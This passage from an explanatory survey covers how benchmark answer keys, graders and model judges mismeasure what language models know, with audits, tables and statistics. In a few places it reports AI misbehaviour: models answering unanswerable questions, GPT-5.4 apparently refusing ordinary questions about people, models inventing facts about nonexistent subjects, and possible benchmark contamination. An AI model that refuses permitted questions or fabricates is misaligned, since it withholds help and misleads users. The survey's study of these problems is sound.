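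*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that some of the knowledge found by probes may not be deeply hidden, and that the right context could bring it out. Gekhman and colleagues asked each question in only one wording, so their results don't rule this out. A model that fails to answer a question in 1,000 attempts might answer it correctly if the question followed a paragraph about Swedish buses.

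### Why models answer when they should abstain

A model may also contain signs that it should not answer, and answer anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half the questions could be answered. The rest either had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information.

The researchers compared a model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin something like "I don't know", just before it wrote its first word. The difference predicted what the model did next 97.6% of the time. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average score of 81%, but still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

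Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model responsible for this decision by testing which ones could be switched off without affecting it. In the typical model, about 5% of the parts mattered. The parts that made answering more likely were mostly in earlier layers. Those that made abstaining more likely came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening these later parts reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 30% to 20%, but increased the share of answerable questions that the models declined to answer from 32% to 42%.

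A small classifier that read these parts worked better. It made the right decision 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more than the models alone, and wrongly declined only 13% of the answerable questions. It also improved decisions on two sets of questions it had not been trained on.

These results concern questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions with known answers, such as a model's claim that Lindgren was born in Norway, so a model might still contain no sign that such an answer is wrong.

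## Wrong answer keys, unreliable graders and tests that miss what a model knows

The methods described so far mostly assume that the answer key is right. The correction for guessing relies on this, and so did Gekhman and colleagues when they labelled answers for their probes. But if a key says that Astrid Lindgren was born in Norway, a model that guesses "Norway" scores higher than one that knows she was born in Sweden.

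### How often answer keys are wrong

Many errors in answer keys are ordinary slips. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives several examples. In one multiple-choice question, options C and D name the same fallacy, but only C counts as correct. In another question, the original solution gives 6, but the key has a different number.

When a program calculates the answer key, one mistake can affect many answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tax benchmark whose program didn't follow an instruction that a certain amount can't fall below zero. Correcting this changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key.

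Models that write test questions make mistakes too. In *LivingArena*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) had ten models write questions for one another, and three other models, acting as judges, had to approve each question and its answer first. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of the approved questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30% of the questions it wrote. In some rejected questions, the writer's calculations contradicted the answer it submitted.

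Expert review doesn't prevent errors in answer keys either. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. It fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and dropped another 12, a total of 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

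Auditors can also disagree about how many answers are wrong. In 2025 the company FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published evidence. The benchmark's creators ran their own check and put the error rate at 18%.

Such high rates come partly from how designers select hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and a question with a wrong key easily passes that filter. Suppose 5 of 100 draft questions have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 76 of the other 95. The filter removes those 76, leaving 19 sound questions and 5 faulty ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

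Questions that every model fails are suspicious for the same reason. *MMGist* (2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 questions about images. All 12 failed 695 of them, and people found defects in 27.8% of those.

### Who is at fault when a model fails

In the most detailed recent audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions from six benchmarks and decided whether each apparent failure was the fault of the benchmark, the grader or the model. Missing assumptions counted as benchmark errors. For example, one question asked for an energy without specifying a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

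| Benchmark | Question or key at fault | Grader at fault | Model at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics (from Humanity's Last Exam) | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | not known | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | not known | 2 |
| All | 194 | 95 | 19 |

By this count, the model was at fault in 19 of 308 cases. On the first four benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt, so the 63% figure for faulty questions doesn't apply to physics questions in general.

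This selection also affects the corrected scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of the 116 that remained. The model had about 96 correct answers before and 91 after, so the whole rise came from removing questions. Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but faulty questions that the model happened to pass stayed in. The model's lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 to 3 points, which may partly reflect which model's failures the physicists checked.

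The CMT-Benchmark result is stronger evidence, because the physicists repaired 29 questions and removed only one of 50. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Correcting a benchmark can change rankings as well as scores. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from last of three models, with 26.5%, to first, with 90.2%, mostly because the original grader had rejected correct answers. But rankings often change little. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch AI found higher scores and similar rankings on the corrected FrontierMath, and Balepur and colleagues saw small shifts after removing badly written questions.

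### Why key errors matter most near the top

Suppose 4% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, and a model scores a point only when it knows the answer and the key is right. The table shows how many of the model's lost points are due to errors in the key.

| Share of answers the model knows | Score | Share of lost points due to wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.0% | 4% |
| 90% | 86.4% | 26% |
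| 99% | 95.0% | 80% |

The wrong keys cause four out of five of the strongest model's apparent errors but hardly matter for the weakest model. A model that improves from knowing 98% of the answers to 99% halves its real errors, but its score rises only from 94.1% to 95.0%.

A model that always gives the true answer can score at most 96% on this test. Any model that scores higher must be matching some of the wrong answers in the key, perhaps because it memorised them.

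### Finding wrong keys without experts

Designers often build new benchmarks from old ones and copy the errors along with the questions. To find such errors cheaply, Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used item response theory, which educators use to spot faulty questions. They describe the chance that a model matches the key as

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

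Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The parameter c is the lowest possible chance of matching the key, which allows for guessing. The important parameter is d, the chance that an extremely strong model matches the key. It should be close to 1 for a sound question, however hard.

Land and Bikel fit the formula to each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, the strong models are probably right and the answer key is wrong. They used results from 114 models on seven benchmarks, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong labels. In one of these questions, the preferred answer was that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan.

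But GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong by combining the opinions of several strong models. Both the method and the check therefore depend on strong models being right, and if those models share a misconception, a correct label could look like an error.

Agreement with wrong labels can also reveal contamination. One reward model, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with the suspect labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel think its developers may have trained it on the same data or tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

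### Finding the answer in the text

Even with a correct key, the grader first has to work out which answer the model gave. The simplest software searches for set phrases such as "Answer: C". *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model reasons about deserts and concludes that "the most probable answer may be C". The software finds no answer there, although C is correct.

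To measure how often this happens, Molfese and colleagues had people read 1,000 responses from eight small models. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as the classical correction for guessing:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

| How the grader found the answer | Kappa when models reasoned first | Kappa when the prompt required a fixed format |
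|---|---|---|
| Searching for set phrases | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| A model trained to extract answers | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| A second person | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The method used to extract answers can change the conclusion of an experiment. With the phrase search, the models averaged 57.6% on a corrected version of MMLU when they reasoned first and 57.7% when they had to use a fixed format, so reasoning appeared to make no difference. With the extraction model, they averaged 60.3% and 58.0%. The phrase search found no answer in 8.2% of the responses with reasoning. These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones probably follow formats better.

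Grading software can also reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the key. In a PHYBench problem about a rope around three balls of weight P, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension as P/(3√6). The key has √6P/18, which is equal, but the grader compared how the two formulas were written and gave no points.

### How well model judges agree with people

Answer matching works as well as it does because a model judge can recognise that two formulas are equal, but model judges also have faults. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human verdicts. On MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two chatbot answers, the judges agreed with them 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51.

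Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it, because 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when two verdicts are equally common. The percentages also leave out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa presumably includes them. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

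A judge can be consistent and still be biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B scored above 0.95 for consistency when they judged the same pairs again, but they favoured one position in about 63% and 69% of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no such preference.

Evidence is mixed on whether model judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added harmless padding to answers and found a bias of 0.55 in a very small judge and about 0.13 in stronger ones. Both results may be right, because padding could still change the verdicts of a judge that has no general preference for longer answers. Few people who use model judges check for length bias. Of 49 healthcare studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare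 and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), one tested for it and three tested for position bias.

For short factual answers, judges seem to be too strict more often than too lenient. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that compared 624 answers with a key accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the key was incomplete. Giving judges relevant facts as well as the key made them much more likely to accept correct answers missing from the key.

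On hard problems, the choice of judge can change which model ranks first. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) compares two judges, the benchmark's own Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, on five models' answers to 4,181 olympiad problems. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first only when GPT-5 mini was the judge. On the hardest problems, one model's score differed by 12 points between the judges. Mathematicians examined 100 of the judges' disagreements and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of those not caused by faulty questions or answer keys.

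### When the judge and the key disagree

Judges given a wrong answer key may ignore it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct keys with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the new key. On science questions, when the new key was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy in grading by the key fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell by only 2.3 points. Judges often rejected answers that clearly matched the new key.

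In other tests, judges followed a wrong key too closely. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that judges given a deliberately false solution marked some correct answers close to zero. Ballon and colleagues found a similar case in a problem that asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs. GPT-5 gave a general rule that also covers other valid pairs, such as 9 and 2 (9 × 2 − 1 is 17, which divides 9² + 2² = 85). GPT-5 mini marked the answer wrong because it was instructed to treat the key as correct.

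A judge that always follows the key repeats the key's errors. A judge that relies on its own answers will correct some of those errors, but it may also reject a right answer that it doesn't know, such as the name of a prime minister who took office after its training. Similarly, *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question before grading it, and found that they graded better when their own answer was right and worse when it was wrong. It would be safer for the judge to report when its answer conflicts with the key, so that a person can check the key.

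### Questions that a knowledgeable model fails

A test can require things that have little to do with the knowledge it is meant to measure. FrontierMath requires the answer as a Python function that runs in at most 30 seconds, so a model that has solved the problem but writes slow code gets no credit. A model also scores zero if it reaches the limit of a million tokens before submitting an answer. Such limits are hard to avoid because computation costs money, but they mean that a model can score zero for reasons other than not knowing the answer.

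Some questions are impossible to answer as written. Ballon and colleagues found 61 olympiad problems that originally came with an image, which was usually missing from the benchmark. One was to find the perimeter of "the figure shown". GPT-5 replied that it couldn't see a figure and asked for the side lengths, and the judge marked this wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) suggests keeping unanswerable medical questions but changing the key to "not available", so that the model earns the point by abstaining.

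Models can correctly answer questions that don't contain enough information to solve. One problem asked for the smallest positive integer that appeared in no problem statement at a particular 2023 competition. Nobody could work this out without seeing the competition's problems, but GPT-5 gave the correct number and received credit. It may have guessed or remembered the problems.

A model may also withhold an answer that it knows.

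### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move.

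The models solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that point they also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on how these models reason.

Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied within days that the tests were at fault. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, far too many to write out in the 64,000 tokens available. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they did well.

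The reply also had weaknesses. Lawsen, who had listed Claude Opus as an author, later said that it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. The token limit explains only the failures on the largest towers. If each move takes about ten tokens, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 discs, but the models were already failing with ten. They also failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The program appears in many textbooks, so a model may simply remember it. When Shojaee and colleagues put the method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same number of discs.

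Occasional slips could also explain the failures, apart from limited reasoning or limited space. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete all 1,023 moves for ten discs only 36% of the time. Most people who understand the method would probably slip somewhere in a thousand moves too. The Apple results are good evidence that these models couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure, but much weaker evidence that they didn't understand it.

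Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests with both puzzles. When they used only solvable river crossings, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they could give the solution in stages. These results support Lawsen on the river crossings and Apple on the Tower of Hanoi.

### Knowledge that nobody asks about

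A benchmark can also miss knowledge because no question covers it. Designers choose questions that occur to them and that are easy to grade. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, call this availability bias and try to avoid it with their benchmark, BeQu. They prompt a model to list every fact it knows about a subject, in the form (Astrid Lindgren, birthplace, Vimmerby).

BeQu has 10,000 subjects, sampled at random from Wikipedia and then filtered for suitability. Each comes with a reference corpus made up of its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. A model judge compares the model's statements with this corpus in both directions:

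precision = statements that the corpus supports / all statements by the model

recall = reference facts that the model's statements cover / all reference facts

The overall score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models on 500 of the subjects.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% | 0.452 |
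| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% | 0.402 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.4% | 12.4% | 0.213 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% | 0.162 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.6% | 5.6% | 0.093 |

Recall depends on what a model mentions as well as what it has stored, so Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest recall, may have stored some of the 65% of facts it left out. Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 17.2% at low reasoning effort to 30.6% at high, and the number of subjects it left blank fell from 90 to 15. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes it less likely to talk about people.

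The prompt may also lower models' recall. According to the prompt, 5 or 10 facts may be enough for a little-known subject, while the reference lists average 110 facts per subject. But changing the suggested numbers made only a moderate difference. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 20.7% with the smallest range to 27.4%.

Giordano and Razniewski also asked three models about 100 subjects meant to be nonexistent, such as the Valdora Strait. GPT-5.4 made statements about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. Some of these statements may be true, because the list includes the iPhone 19 Pro, which a model could truthfully describe as a possible future Apple phone.

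The reference corpus is incomplete. In a check on 100 subjects, 20 web documents contained only 41% of the information in 200 documents. A true but obscure statement can therefore count against a model's precision. The judge, a small Gemma model, agreed with people on 80% of 200 test cases. It rarely accepted false statements, but it was sometimes too literal. For example, when one model described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and listed its connections, the judge gave no credit for the fact that the line is a branch line. These limits affect all the models, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

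### How precise a score is

Even a test with perfect keys and graders has only a limited number of questions. Suppose a model gets 80% of 200 questions right, and the questions are a random sample of those the tester cares about. The 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/200) = 0.80 ± 0.055

So the model's accuracy on all such questions is probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions. Asking the same 200 questions again only averages out the randomness in the model's answers. If many questions concern the same text, the true interval is wider, because the model tends to get those questions right or wrong together.

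Suppose a second model gets 76% on the same questions. If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the difference is 4 points with a margin of error of about 8, so it is too small to show which model is better. But both models answered the same questions, so the tester can compare them question by question. This paired comparison depends only on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table shows two ways the scores could have arisen.

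| | Models mostly agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 150 | 122 |
| Only the first right | 10 | 38 |
| Only the second right | 2 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 38 | 10 |
| Difference, with 95% margin | 4 ± 3.3 points | 4 ± 8.1 points |

In the first case, the first model is probably better, but in the second the difference could easily be due to chance. The margin is 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where n is the number of questions and b and c are the numbers of questions that only one of the models got right. A reader can't calculate it from the two scores alone, so testers need to publish the results for each question.

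Paired comparison also reduces the effect of wrong answer keys, since two models that both give the correct answer lose the same point. That may be why the FrontierMath rankings held while the scores rose. Paired comparison doesn't help when an error affects one model more than another, as when a grader rejects one model's way of writing formulas.

### What benchmark designers should state

Validity is the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion drawn from it. A margin of error doesn't show whether a test measures what its name suggests. WinoGrande, for example, is a well-known test of common sense in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to, but the researcher Yanai Elazar told Ananya that it just tests pronoun identification.

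In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used statistical methods to compare models. They ask designers to define the ability they want to measure and explain why success on the task is evidence of it. They also ask designers to state how they chose the questions and what they reused from older benchmarks, check for contamination, and keep unrelated demands, such as a difficult output format, from affecting the score.

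Bean and colleagues also want designers to analyse the errors that models make instead of only counting them. This takes time, but it is how Ansari and colleagues discovered that the model hadn't caused most of the apparent failures in their audit. Error analysis would probably have exposed the unsolvable river crossings too, since no model could have passed them.
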